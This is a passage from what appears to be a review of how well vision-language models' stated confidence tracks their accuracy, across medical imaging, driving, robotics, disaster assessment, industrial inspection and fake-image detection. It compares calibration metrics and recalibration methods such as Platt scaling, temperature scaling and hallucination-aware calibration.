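The ECE of stated confidence is less clear for ultrasound. Han and colleagues report that a combined score, explained below, had the lowest ECE of their measures for GPT-5 (0.098) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.192), so stated confidence had a higher ECE for both models.

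### Doctors are overconfident on hard cases too

People who interpret medical images can also be overconfident. Researchers at the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam hospital asked 28 radiologists and 50 other medical professionals, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, to decide whether each of 48 bone X-rays showed a tumour or healthy bone. Gueta (2026) reports in *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, an Israeli news article on the study, that only about 37% of diagnoses on the hard cases were right, while confidence stayed at about 80%.

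Guessing between two answers would have given 50%, so the hard X-rays must have misled the readers. The resulting 43-point gap is larger than any model's in Byun and colleagues' comparison. Because it covers only the hard cases, it does not show that doctors are more overconfident than VLMs. If the researchers classed X-rays as hard because readers got them wrong, that selection would itself create part of the gap.

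*Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on a similar task, using 257 X-rays of normal bones and bone tumours from the online collection Radiopaedia. The journal version reports that the models were systematically overconfident. The models and the Haifa participants were given different X-rays, so the two studies cannot show which group's confidence was further from its accuracy.

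Human overconfidence was more moderate in skin cancer diagnosis. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, dermatologists, trainees and medical students were right on 62.8% of their attempts at ten melanoma cases, and their mean confidence was 69.2%. Readers at every stage of training were overconfident, and the students' confidence matched their accuracy least well. In 12.1% of attempts, the reader missed the melanoma and recommended doing nothing.

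These results concern the level of confidence. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of facial melanoma, suggests that human confidence can still separate right answers from wrong ones. It reports that readers tended to be right when they were more confident. High-confidence assessments were right 75.9% to 79.9% of the time in all four groups of readers, despite large differences in experience. A clinic could therefore interpret "high confidence" in roughly the same way regardless of the reader's experience.

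A fair comparison requires people and models to rate the same cases. They did so in RadLE 2.0, and the radiologists scored higher than every model.

### Some models' confidence is informative

The general view predicts an AUROC near 0.5 for every organ and every question. The radiology and ultrasound studies both report AUROC for stated confidence and for agreement among repeated answers.

| Model | Questions | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of agreement |
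|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Closed, radiology | 0.600 | 0.551 |
| InternVL3-8B | Closed, radiology | 0.522 | 0.663 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Closed, radiology | 0.558 | 0.598 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open, radiology | 0.710 | 0.643 |
| InternVL3-8B | Open, radiology | 0.614 | 0.764 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Open, radiology | 0.603 | 0.706 |
| GPT-4o | Ultrasound | 0.597 | 0.577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ultrasound | 0.706 | 0.668 |
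| GPT-5 | Ultrasound | 0.719 | 0.740 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Ultrasound | 0.532 | 0.790 |

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 count against the strongest version of the general view, because the 95% intervals for their AUROCs, 0.60 to 0.81 and 0.61 to 0.83, exclude 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on only 49% of cases at its first attempt, so it comes fairly close to combining middling accuracy with informative confidence, which the general view has trouble explaining. The case mix is also less likely to produce this result than it was for brain tumours. The question offers five answers instead of "yes" and "no", so a model can't raise its AUROC by stating more confidence with every "yes".

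An AUROC of 0.72 is useful but modest. GPT-5 got 33% of the ultrasound cases wrong on its first attempt. If confidence on right and wrong answers followed two normal curves of equal width, a gate that accepted the more confident half of the answers would have a selective risk of about 19%. That improves on 33% but is still nearly four times the 5% limit in the follow-up brain MRI audit.

The AUROC of 0.71 for Qwen3-VL-8B on open questions calls for more caution because Byun and colleagues pooled questions about the type of scan with questions about abnormalities. Higher confidence on the easier kind would by itself raise AUROC. A gate could still use this to pass easy questions and hold back hard ones, but a simple rule based on the type of question could do the same.

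Gemini 3 Pro is the least encouraging case. It was the most accurate of the four models on ultrasound, getting 74% of its first answers right, compared with a median of 59% among the website's users. Yet its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 (interval 0.44 to 0.63). That interval is unusually narrow for only 24 wrong answers, which suggests that Gemini 3 Pro gave many cases the same rating.

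Gemini 3 Pro's repeated answers were much more informative than its stated confidence. They agreed more often when the majority answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.79. Across the four models, the AUROC of agreement rises in the same order as accuracy, from GPT-4o through Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro. The argument for better models predicts this order, since a more accurate model should have better evidence about which of its answers are right. Four models are too few to establish the pattern, but Gemini 3 Pro's results show that a model's stated confidence may not reflect this better evidence.

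Han and colleagues also combined the two signals. For each possible answer $i$, they calculated

$$w_i=\frac{n_i}{20}\,\bar c_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the model chose that answer in 20 attempts and $\bar c_i$ is its mean stated confidence when it did. The highest $w_i$ is the Top Weighted Score. For example, an answer that the model chose 15 times with a mean confidence of 90 scores 67.5.

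If a model always stated the same confidence, the Top Weighted Score would rank the cases exactly as agreement does, so any improvement over agreement indicates how much the stated confidence adds. The score's AUROC was 0.826 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.767 for GPT-5, 0.676 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.629 for GPT-4o. These values are between 0.01 and 0.05 higher than those for agreement alone. It was the only measure that was statistically significant for all four models. But with 94 cases, the intervals extend about 0.1 on either side of these values, so the improvements could be due to chance.

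Small samples also make the good results for stated confidence harder to interpret. Averaging a model's ratings over repeated attempts should make them more informative by removing some random variation. It did for Gemini 3 Pro, raising AUROC from 0.53 to 0.66, but it lowered AUROC from 0.71 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.72 to 0.66 for GPT-5. The averaged rating applies to the majority answer rather than the first one, which may explain part of the difference. The first ratings may also have done unusually well on these 94 cases by chance.

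AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* offers a further hint that model confidence can be useful. It reports on a chest imaging study of people working with a language model, in which high model confidence was associated with correct decisions. Easy cases could produce both high confidence and correct decisions, so this association does not establish that the confidence helped anyone decide. The researchers also warn that readers may rely too much on incorrect suggestions when the model explains them well.

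### Correcting the level and the ranking

If stated confidence is simply too high, a hospital can correct it after the model has answered. The most common method, Platt scaling, takes a set of questions with known answers and fits a curve that converts stated confidence $c$ into a probability of being right:

$$s=\sigma(a\,c+d)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $a$ and $d$ are the fitted numbers. Byun and colleagues fitted the curve on some of the questions and tested it on others. The average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones, a far larger drop than any prompt produced.

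The correction curve always rises, however, so it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. InternVL3-8B's AUROC on closed questions was 0.522 both before and after the correction. Because the original confidence contains so little information, a well-fitted curve will give nearly every answer a probability close to the model's overall accuracy. A doctor would then have an accurate figure for how often the model is right, but almost no help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

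To change the order, Byun and colleagues added a second signal and called the result hallucination-aware calibration (HAC). It uses an existing method called VASE to estimate whether an answer depends on the image. The model answers ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered version that should leave the medical content intact. VASE compares the spread of meanings in the two sets and produces a score $h$, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. The formula becomes

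$$s=\sigma(a\,c+b\,h+d).$$

If a model's stated confidence is 95 for two answers, Platt scaling has to give them the same probability, whereas HAC can give a lower one to the answer that seems to depend less on the image.

On open questions, HAC raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.710 to 0.771 for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0.614 to 0.742 for InternVL3-8B and from 0.603 to 0.703 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The average gain across all eight models was 10 percentage points. HAC also reduced calibration error about as much as Platt scaling did.

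Using the hallucination score changed the three models' AUROCs on closed questions by only −0.011 to +0.023, because the score correlated weakly with correctness on those questions. When Byun and colleagues replaced it with the difference between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no", AUROC rose by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 for InternVL3-8B. A hospital can use this difference only if it has access to the model's internal scores.

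HAC needed only 10 to 25 labelled examples to achieve most of its benefit, and going beyond 100 to 200 added little. The numbers fitted on one question collection also worked reasonably well when Byun and colleagues applied them to another, although all three collections are from radiology. The main drawback is that HAC needs 20 extra answers for each question.

Byun and colleagues fitted HAC 160 times, half with stated confidence and half with agreement among repeated answers. Confidence had a weight of zero or more every time, so higher confidence never counted against an answer. In the brain MRI results on healthy volunteers, by contrast, Gemma-4-12B was more confident when it was wrong. But each HAC fit combined many kinds of question, so a reversal on one kind, such as whether an abnormality is present, could go undetected.

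### Separating the gap from low accuracy

Overconfidence clearly extends beyond brain MRI to other radiology images and to breast tissue, although none of these tests of models includes skin photographs, retinal images or electrocardiograms. The extent of poor discrimination is harder to judge because uninformative confidence may only reflect poor image reading, as with the lesion-side question in the August 2026 audit.

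A second signal from the same model helps to separate these explanations. If that signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does, the model has useful information that its stated confidence leaves out. This is the case for Gemini 3 Pro on ultrasound and for InternVL3-8B on both kinds of radiology question, so low accuracy cannot fully explain why their stated confidence is uninformative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, agreement did no better than stated confidence, so the comparison gives no sign of omitted information. Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence did better than agreement, but the gain from HAC on open questions shows that stated confidence still left out some useful information.

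The breast tissue study has no second signal. Mean confidence was 5.6 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.66 if the ratings were normally distributed. But the 5.6-point gap combines results from six very different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 288 of 290 attempts, while Grok 4.2 classified all 58 cases as malignant when Güler and colleagues took the majority of its five runs. If Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated higher confidence than Grok 4.2, part of the gap would come from differences between the models.

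Gemini 3.1 Pro made only two errors, so how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is almost impossible to measure. Its accuracy may not carry over to new patients, because the images have been public since 2008 and may have been in its training data. With the masks, confidence was 0.8 points lower on right answers than on wrong ones. This is weak evidence of poor self-assessment, since accuracy was at chance level and the masks may not contain enough information to identify a cancer. But stated confidence with the masks was clearly too high, averaging 67.6 when it should have been about 50.

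The wrist X-rays contained enough information to get most answers right. Haupt and colleagues trained a conventional image classifier on other X-rays from the same collection, and it was right for 82% of the children. The VLMs failed to read the images, so they had little basis for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The study therefore shows that the VLMs were overconfident, but it cannot separate an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the failure to read the images.

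Its AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.52 also measure something different from those above. Haupt and colleagues converted each answer and its confidence into a score for how likely a fracture was, then measured how well that score separated broken wrists from intact ones. Mean confidence better indicates whether the models recognised their errors. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 79.0 on right answers and 79.2 on wrong ones, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro, it was 90.0 on both.

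GPT-4o looks worse, with a mean stated confidence of 56.1 on right answers and 65.4 on wrong ones, but the share of images with fractures can explain this. Of the 2,298 images, 1,009 (44%) show a fracture, so a model that guesses is right 44% of the time when it says "yes" and 56% of the time when it says "no". GPT-4o mostly stated high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no". If it said "yes" to 70% of the images with an average confidence of 85, and "no" to the rest with a confidence of 5, guessing alone would produce means of about 57 on right answers and 65 on wrong ones.

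The low numbers beside the "no" answers suggest that GPT-4o was often giving the probability of a fracture instead of its confidence in the answer. A deferral gate that treated these numbers as confidence would have sent most of the "no" answers to a doctor and accepted most of the "yes" answers, about half of which were wrong.

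## Evidence from driving, robotics, disaster assessment and industrial inspection

Studies outside medicine often measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. Some use token probabilities, and others use a classifier's score, which is the probability a trained classifier assigns to the category it picks. Both can differ greatly from stated confidence, as *Bigger or Cheaper?* showed for token probability. Only studies that ask for stated confidence test the brain MRI result directly, and outside medicine these are mostly about faked photographs and where pictures were taken.

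### Driving

*Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) names clinical diagnosis and autonomous driving as the high-risk fields where multimodal models' overconfidence first drew attention. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2026) tested five models with at most about 10 billion parameters on questions about road scenes. They calculated ECE and the Brier score from a "predicted confidence", but do not say whether the models stated this number or it came from token probabilities.

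The confidence scores more likely came from token probabilities than from confidence the models stated. On one question set, DriveFusionQA-4B, a model trained for driving questions, had an accuracy of 8.9% and an ECE of 0.312, so its mean confidence was at most their sum, 0.40. The small models in the August 2026 brain MRI audit stated more than 0.8 on average even when they were wrong. It would be unusual, though possible, for a model to state about 0.40 for most of its answers.

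The AUROC in the study comes from a separate score called VAUQ (vision-aware uncertainty quantification), so a model's ECE and AUROC describe different signals. VAUQ combines the spread of the model's token probabilities with an estimate of how much the important parts of the image contribute to the answer.

The four question sets also differ. DrivingVQA has multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests. NuScenes-QA-mini has questions about which objects appear in views from several cameras, how many there are and what they are doing. The model gives free-text answers, which GPT-4 helps to judge. STRIDE-QA Bench requires numerical answers, such as distances, which count as correct if they are within 25% of the true value. Open Spatial Reasoning has only 50 questions, about the three-dimensional layout of a scene. Mammen and colleagues ran each set with clean images and with four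 kinds of corruption: glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches that imitate an obstructed lens.

Glare did the most damage on NuScenes-QA-mini. The table gives each result first for clean images and then for images with glare.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Upper limit on mean confidence | AUROC of VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% → 29.5% | 0.495 → 0.634 | 0.916 → 0.929 | 0.670 → 0.600 |
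| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% → 29.8% | 0.547 → 0.633 | 0.927 → 0.931 | 0.635 → 0.551 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% → 37.2% | 0.295 → 0.404 | 0.740 → 0.776 | 0.647 → 0.521 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% → 36.4% | 0.238 → 0.220 | 0.591 → 0.584 | 0.616 → 0.549 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% → 45.1% | 0.191 → 0.219 | 0.691 → 0.670 | 0.517 → 0.552 |

Mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE, and it reaches that limit if a model is overconfident at every confidence level. This is likely for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B, whose ECE is very high. Qwen3.5-9B lost almost 13 points of accuracy to glare, and if it was overconfident at every level, its mean confidence stayed above 90%. A car that handed control back to the driver when the model's confidence fell would then give hardly any warning. Ferdous found the same pattern with stated confidence on darkened food photographs.

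On DrivingVQA, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by much more than two points. Mammen and colleagues point out that its questions combine the scene with driving knowledge, so a model may answer some of them from the rules of the road alone. The steady accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the models cope well with poor images.

DriveFusionQA-4B had the lowest ECE on clean DrivingVQA images, 0.135, but its AUROC was 0.490. Mammen and colleagues suggest that its confidence may be reasonable on average but not very useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC cannot support the second claim, because it was calculated from VAUQ scores and not from the confidence used for the ECE. The low ECE is also less impressive than it looks, because the model was right 50.4% of the time and its Brier score of 0.272 is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving a confidence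 of 0.5.

The Brier score does allow a rough check on discrimination. If $c$ is confidence, $\bar c$ its mean, $a$ accuracy and $z$ correctness (1 or 0), then

$$\mathrm{Brier}=(\bar c-a)^2+\mathrm{Var}(c)+a(1-a)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,z).$$

Dividing the covariance by $a(1-a)$ gives the difference between mean confidence on right and wrong answers. The study does not give the variance of confidence, but a variance cannot be negative, so setting it to zero gives the smallest difference that fits the other figures. For Qwen3.5-9B on clean NuScenes-QA-mini images, with ECE standing in for $\bar c-a$, the result is

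$$\frac{0.495^2+0.421\times0.579-0.475}{2\times0.421\times0.579}\approx0.03.$$

So if it was overconfident throughout, its confidence was at least about 3 points higher on right answers. The same calculation gives at least 4 points for Gemma4-E4B and 6 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Part of this difference may come from the mix of questions, since a model can be both more accurate and more confident when detecting a bus than when counting pedestrians. On DrivingVQA, the lower limit is practically zero for all five models, so those figures are compatible with confidence being unrelated to correctness.

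VAUQ's AUROC varied widely between question sets. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B on clean images, it was 0.336 on STRIDE-QA Bench and 0.742 on Open Spatial Reasoning. The higher figure comes from only 50 questions and has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, which still leaves it above 0.5. The same score therefore tended to rank wrong answers above right ones on one set of road questions and did the opposite on the other. This resembles the change of sign between glioma patients and healthy volunteers, although the signal is different and the study does not identify the cause.

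Mammen and colleagues applied a method that uses a model's own attention to emphasise the relevant parts of the image. It raised Alpamayo-1.5-10B's accuracy on clean DrivingVQA images by 7.4 points but worsened its ECE, Brier score and AUROC, which is some evidence that improving accuracy does not necessarily improve confidence estimates. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence must have risen by more than its accuracy.

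### Robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", and outputs movements for a robot. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, derived confidence from token probabilities. In OpenVLA, one of their four models, each command has seven tokens, one for each dimension of the movement, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper. Confidence is the average probability of the chosen tokens:

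$$c=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\max_k p^{(d)}_k$$

where $p^{(d)}_k$ is the probability of option $k$ for dimension $d$. If six tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the seventh has 0.30, the average is still 0.86. A single doubtful dimension hardly lowers it, even if a mistake in that dimension would knock over the bottle.

These probabilities apply to the robot's next movement, while calibration depends on whether it completes the task. A model can assign a high probability to its next movement in an attempt that is bound to fail. This loosely resembles Kumaran's finding that stated confidence in text models follows commitment to an answer, but here the mismatch arises because the probabilities don't directly measure task success. Zollo and Zemel treat their link to task success as something to test.

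Zollo and Zemel ran 500 simulated attempts in each group of tasks and measured confidence before the robot first moved. Across 22 combinations of model and task group, the Brier score generally got worse as the failure rate rose. This is partly arithmetic, because the score's $a(1-a)$ term, where $a$ is the success rate, grows as $a$ falls from 100% towards 50%. ECE tended to be lower where OpenVLA and MolmoAct succeeded more often, but showed no clear trend for UniVLA and NORA. Zollo and Zemel suggest that UniVLA and NORA's more compressed encoding of movements may weaken the link between token probability and success.

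They also compared each model with a baseline that assigned the model's mean confidence to every attempt, to see how much of the trend came from average confidence. Average confidence explained only part of the trend. Better performance therefore went with better calibration in two of the four designs, which is limited support for the view that the gap narrows as models improve.

Confidence was most informative partway through a task. OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway, and the difference in confidence between successful and failed attempts tended to be largest around then, before shrinking again near the end. For example, after the robot has knocked over a bottle, the model may still assign a high probability to the next movement.

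Averaging confidence over all steps so far separated successes from failures better, but usually made ECE worse because confidence stayed too high on failed attempts. Averaging the initial confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut OpenVLA's ECE by up to about 40%. All of these tests were run in simulation, so they don't establish how the models would behave with real objects and cameras.

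In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a small physical self-driving race car, but they used a purpose-built predictor of whether it would remain safe, not a VLM. They lowered the predictor's score when the camera image looked unlike the training images. Under darkness, blur, a steering fault and delayed processing, average ECE was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method they tried. Checking the image alone also caught most steering and timing faults, because bad steering soon leads to unfamiliar camera views. This correction addresses the failure that glare exposed in the driving models, where confidence stays high as the image gets worse, but neither study applied it to a VLM's stated confidence.

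### Disaster damage

For disaster damage, confidence is a classifier's score. In *DamageArbiter*, Yang, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers to sort 2,556 street-view images from Horseshoe Beach, Florida, into mild, moderate and severe damage after Hurricane Milton. The vision transformers (ViT) used only the image, a second group used only a written description of it, and a third used both through CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text.

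Only the CLIP classifiers that take both image and text are VLMs by the researchers' definition. Unlike the models in the brain MRI audits, which answer in text, these use a small classifier on top of CLIP to pick one of the three damage levels.

Yang, Zou and colleagues call an error overconfident when the classifier gives the category it chose a probability at least 0.4 higher than the correct one. The table gives the share of each classifier's errors that are overconfident. The captions came from GPT-4o-mini or from people.

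| Classifier | Input | Accuracy | Errors that are overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Image | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| Text encoder, human captions | Text | 67.1% | 53.3% |
| CLIP, GPT-4o-mini captions | Image and text | 72.4% | 0% |
| CLIP, human captions | Image and text | 74.2% | 0% |
| DamageArbiter | Combines ViT and CLIP | 75.9% | 16.5% |

The 70.6% is not comparable with the confidently-wrong rates in the brain MRI audit because it is a share of errors, while those are shares of all answers. ViT-B/32 got about a quarter of the images wrong, so overconfident errors made up 18% of its answers. With three categories, every error with a probability of at least 0.8 meets the researchers' condition for overconfidence. The confidently-wrong rate was therefore at most 18%, compared with 33% to 46% on brain MRI.

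CLIP's result is weaker evidence against a general gap than it looks, because it concerns only how high the scores were. With three categories, a difference below 0.4 means that no wrong answer had a probability of 0.7 or more. A classifier that assigned 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to the categories for every image would also never make an overconfident error, but its scores would not help anyone find the wrong answers. Adding text does not automatically remove overconfidence either, since about half of the text-only classifiers' errors were overconfident.

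DamageArbiter, the combined system, takes the shared answer when ViT and CLIP agree. When they disagree, a simple statistical model chooses between them using their scores. The two agreed on 2,041 images, where the researchers reported CLIP's lower probabilities as the system's confidence. All of the system's overconfident errors, about 100, must therefore come from the other 515 images. If the researchers had reported ViT's probabilities for the agreed images, the share of overconfident errors would almost certainly have been higher, even though the answers would have been the same. The fall from 70.6% to 16.5% is therefore partly due to the choice of which model's probabilities to report.

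### Industrial inspection

*M3-AD* (2026) claims that multimodal models make confident but unreliable decisions about industrial defects. Its main results measure how well models detect defects, identify their type and locate them. Errors were common. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, averaged 66.6% accuracy across surface textures, workpieces and electronic components. But the results do not show how confident the models were when they made those errors. The paper also sorts its training images into easy and hard by whether another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, classified them correctly, not by how confident that model was.

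The training method in *M3-AD* does give an indirect view of whether a model can catch its own mistakes. The model can reconsider its first answer before giving a final one. In the second stage of training, it gains 1 point for correcting a wrong answer, loses 1 for spoiling a right one and loses 0.5 if reconsidering makes no difference. Suppose that reconsidering always led to the right answer and that keeping the first answer earned nothing. With a probability $p$ that the first answer is wrong, reconsidering would pay, on this reward alone, when

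$$p-0.5(1-p)>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\tfrac13.$$

The reward therefore encourages the model to act on doubts above a certain level. After training, final answers were more accurate than first answers in all three product groups, so the model corrected more errors than it introduced. The improvement could come from recognising doubtful answers or from a second look at the image. Comparing how often the model reconsidered right and wrong first answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

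*UACR* (Li, Chen and Yang, 2026) measures the uncertainty of a small, fast detector rather than that of the VLM. The detector gives each product image an anomaly score. If the score is well below the detector's threshold for a defect, the image passes as normal. If it is close to the threshold or above it, a VLM examines the image and makes the final decision. *UACR* measures uncertainty as the distance between the score and the threshold. Li and colleagues state that the setting for which scores count as close is not a calibrated probability of error.

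With Qwen3.5-9B as the VLM, this arrangement averaged 93.2% accuracy over four datasets, compared with 83.5% for the detector alone and 80.0% for the VLM alone. It sent 45% of images to the VLM. The comparison with the VLM alone overstates the arrangement's advantage, because the standalone VLM had no extra training on defects. Still, the results show that an inspection system can select images for a closer look without using a VLM's stated confidence.

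The VLM here receives the doubtful cases, as a person does in a deferral gate. Its confident mistakes matter more because no further check follows. Neither *M3-AD* nor Li and colleagues provide the figures needed to count these mistakes.

### Faked photographs and unknown places

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, did ask 19 VLMs to state their confidence. Each model saw 198 portraits (66 real photographs and 132 AI-made versions of such photographs), answered "real" or "AI", and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The panel included several leading closed models, a type of model that the brain MRI audits left out.

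Kim and colleagues describe the models' confidence as largely uninformative about whether their answers were correct. They found it inflated in the 14 models they tested in June 2026 and improving in the leading models they tested in July. The best of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, above the 88.5% average of adults in their twenties. Higher accuracy alone would make the same stated confidence look less inflated, so the improvement does not by itself show that the models' confidence became more useful for identifying errors.

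Among 1,667 adults, those who rated themselves as more confident tended to be more accurate, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.38. This correlation compares people with one another, which is a different test from whether a model's confidence distinguishes its own correct answers from its incorrect ones.

The "calibration" in the paper's title mostly refers to a lean towards one of the two answers, rather than to whether confidence matches correctness. Adults of all ages showed almost no lean, but most models did. Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 AI portraits but also called 15 of the 66 real ones AI. All its "real" answers were therefore right, while about 10% of its "AI" answers were wrong. If only one portrait in a hundred were AI, about 96% of its "AI" answers would be wrong, by the same calculation as for rare tumours.

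A similar bias may explain a more extreme result on legal evidence. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 authentic photographs of the sort people submit in disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food, and made 1,200 synthetic counterparts with six image generators. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. In all four models, higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy.

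None of the four models called an authentic photograph synthetic, so all of their "synthetic" answers were right and every mistake was an "authentic" answer. If the models stated more confidence with "authentic", that alone could make their stated confidence higher on wrong answers than on right ones, as it did for Gemma-4-12B on healthy volunteers. The large share of synthetic images would strengthen this effect, but a more balanced set would not reverse it. As long as the models never call an authentic photograph synthetic, "synthetic" is the more reliable answer in any set that contains both kinds.

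Having a person check the images would not reliably catch the best fakes. The models detected an average of 5.9% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, while the 136 lay participants were right about these images 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a photograph is authentic.

In an earlier test, the wording of the prompt may have affected the confidence that models stated. *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (2025) asked four commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded) for a verdict and a confidence percentage. The prompt gave "82% confident it's real" as an example and required an account of limitations whenever confidence was below 80%, so a model could avoid the extra requirement by stating at least 80%. For some images,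 both the verdict and the confidence changed when the researchers repeated the query.

Stated confidence was more informative when models identified where a picture was taken. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) reports that higher confidence generally went with more accurate locations within GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Confidence was not reliably comparable between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported higher confidence than o3, although the two performed about equally well on one of the datasets, so a threshold chosen for o3 would accept a different share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. Some places are also much easier to recognise than others, and confidence could track accuracy just by reflecting how easy each picture is.

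Checking a location someone else has claimed seems harder. In *GeoContext* (2026), none of five VLMs could tell a true claim from a false one that placed the location a street away. When the models accepted a false claim, they were mostly confident. This shows that confident errors occur, but not whether the models were more confident when the claim was true.

Some frontier models in these tests stated too much confidence, which extends one part of the brain MRI result beyond medicine. Discrimination, however, varied by task. Higher confidence went with lower accuracy on legal evidence, had little relation to accuracy on portraits, and went with higher accuracy within some models on locations. This variation fits the view that the gap depends on the task better than it fits the prediction of an AUROC near 0.5 everywhere. The driving, robot and hurricane results include confident errors like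 those in the MRI result, but the robot and hurricane results use signals other than stated confidence, and the source of the driving confidence is unknown.

There appear to be no published tests of stated confidence in satellite imagery or baggage screening. *OmniEarth* (2026) compared 19 VLMs on 28 kinds of satellite imagery task and found limitations in fine detail, reasoning and robustness. *OneFocus* (2026) proposes a VLM that reads baggage X-rays. Prohibited items are rare in ordinary luggage, so the mix of cases would matter as much in a test of baggage screening as it does for tumours.

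## Whether other confidence signals carry across domains

Some VLMs have information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect, as Gemini 3 Pro's repeated answers on ultrasound cases showed. A developer could try to use this information by estimating confidence from another signal, such as the model's internal state, or by training the model to state its confidence more accurately. Both methods need examples with known answers, which are expensive in fields like radiology, so they would be much more useful if training or calibration on one kind of image also worked on others.

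### The limits of recalibration

The cheapest repair is to recalibrate the stated number, as Byun and colleagues did with Platt scaling. Temperature scaling is a similar method that divides the log-odds of the confidence $c$ by a fitted number $T$:

$$g(c)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

Like a Platt curve, this function always rises (for any positive $T$), so

$$c_i>c_j \iff g(c_i)>g(c_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \{i: c_i\ge t\}=\{i: g(c_i)\ge g(t)\}.$$

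AUROC therefore stays the same, and so does a deferral gate's selective risk at any given coverage, however far ECE falls.

In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026), temperature scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence on small image patches of colorectal tissue from 0.553 to 0.106 for MedGemma-27B and from 0.535 to 0.146 for Gemma-3-27B. But the fitted temperature was 200 for both models, the highest value the search allowed. At that temperature, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.504 and a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.501, so nearly every answer ends up at about one half. If the models were overconfident throughout, they were right on less than half of the patches. Temperature scaling can't lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so the fit would have raised the temperature to the limit to get as close to 0.5 as possible.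 The researchers sensibly draw no conclusion about calibration from the lower ECE.

A conversion can change the order if it uses more than the stated confidence, as Byun and colleagues' hallucination score did. Fitting separate curves to "yes" and "no" answers would also change the order.

A curve fitted to one dataset may not hold for another either. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* tested three image classifiers that look for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. After temperature scaling, their ECE was between 0.014 and 0.022 on the development data. On another collection with the same disease and type of image, their probabilities still exceeded their accuracy by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026), a review, warns that calibration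 often deteriorates after such a change even when accuracy does not, and recommends rechecking it after adapting a model to new data.

Dhinagar and colleagues' CALM-VLM combines temperature scaling with abstention on three-dimensional brain scans. They fine-tuned an existing medical VLM to recognise Alzheimer's disease and stroke, scaled its output token probabilities, and had it abstain when these indicated uncertainty. On MRI data from ten countries, coverage-adjusted AUC rose by 5% to 13%, and the calibrated model reached 0.951 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.905 for stroke. This AUC measures how well the model separates diagnoses, not how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If each task has two possible answers, scaling alone cannot change the AUC, so the gain must come from leaving out the doubtful scans, which suggests that the model's token probabilities are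 informative on these scans. The independent test sets are evidence that this carries over between hospitals, but they involve the same two diseases and the same kind of scan.

### Information in the model's internal state

In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained two small VLMs on SLAKE, a collection of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The training raised accuracy from 44% to 64% for Qwen3-VL-2B and from 48% to 68% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, but also pushed most stated confidences close to the maximum.

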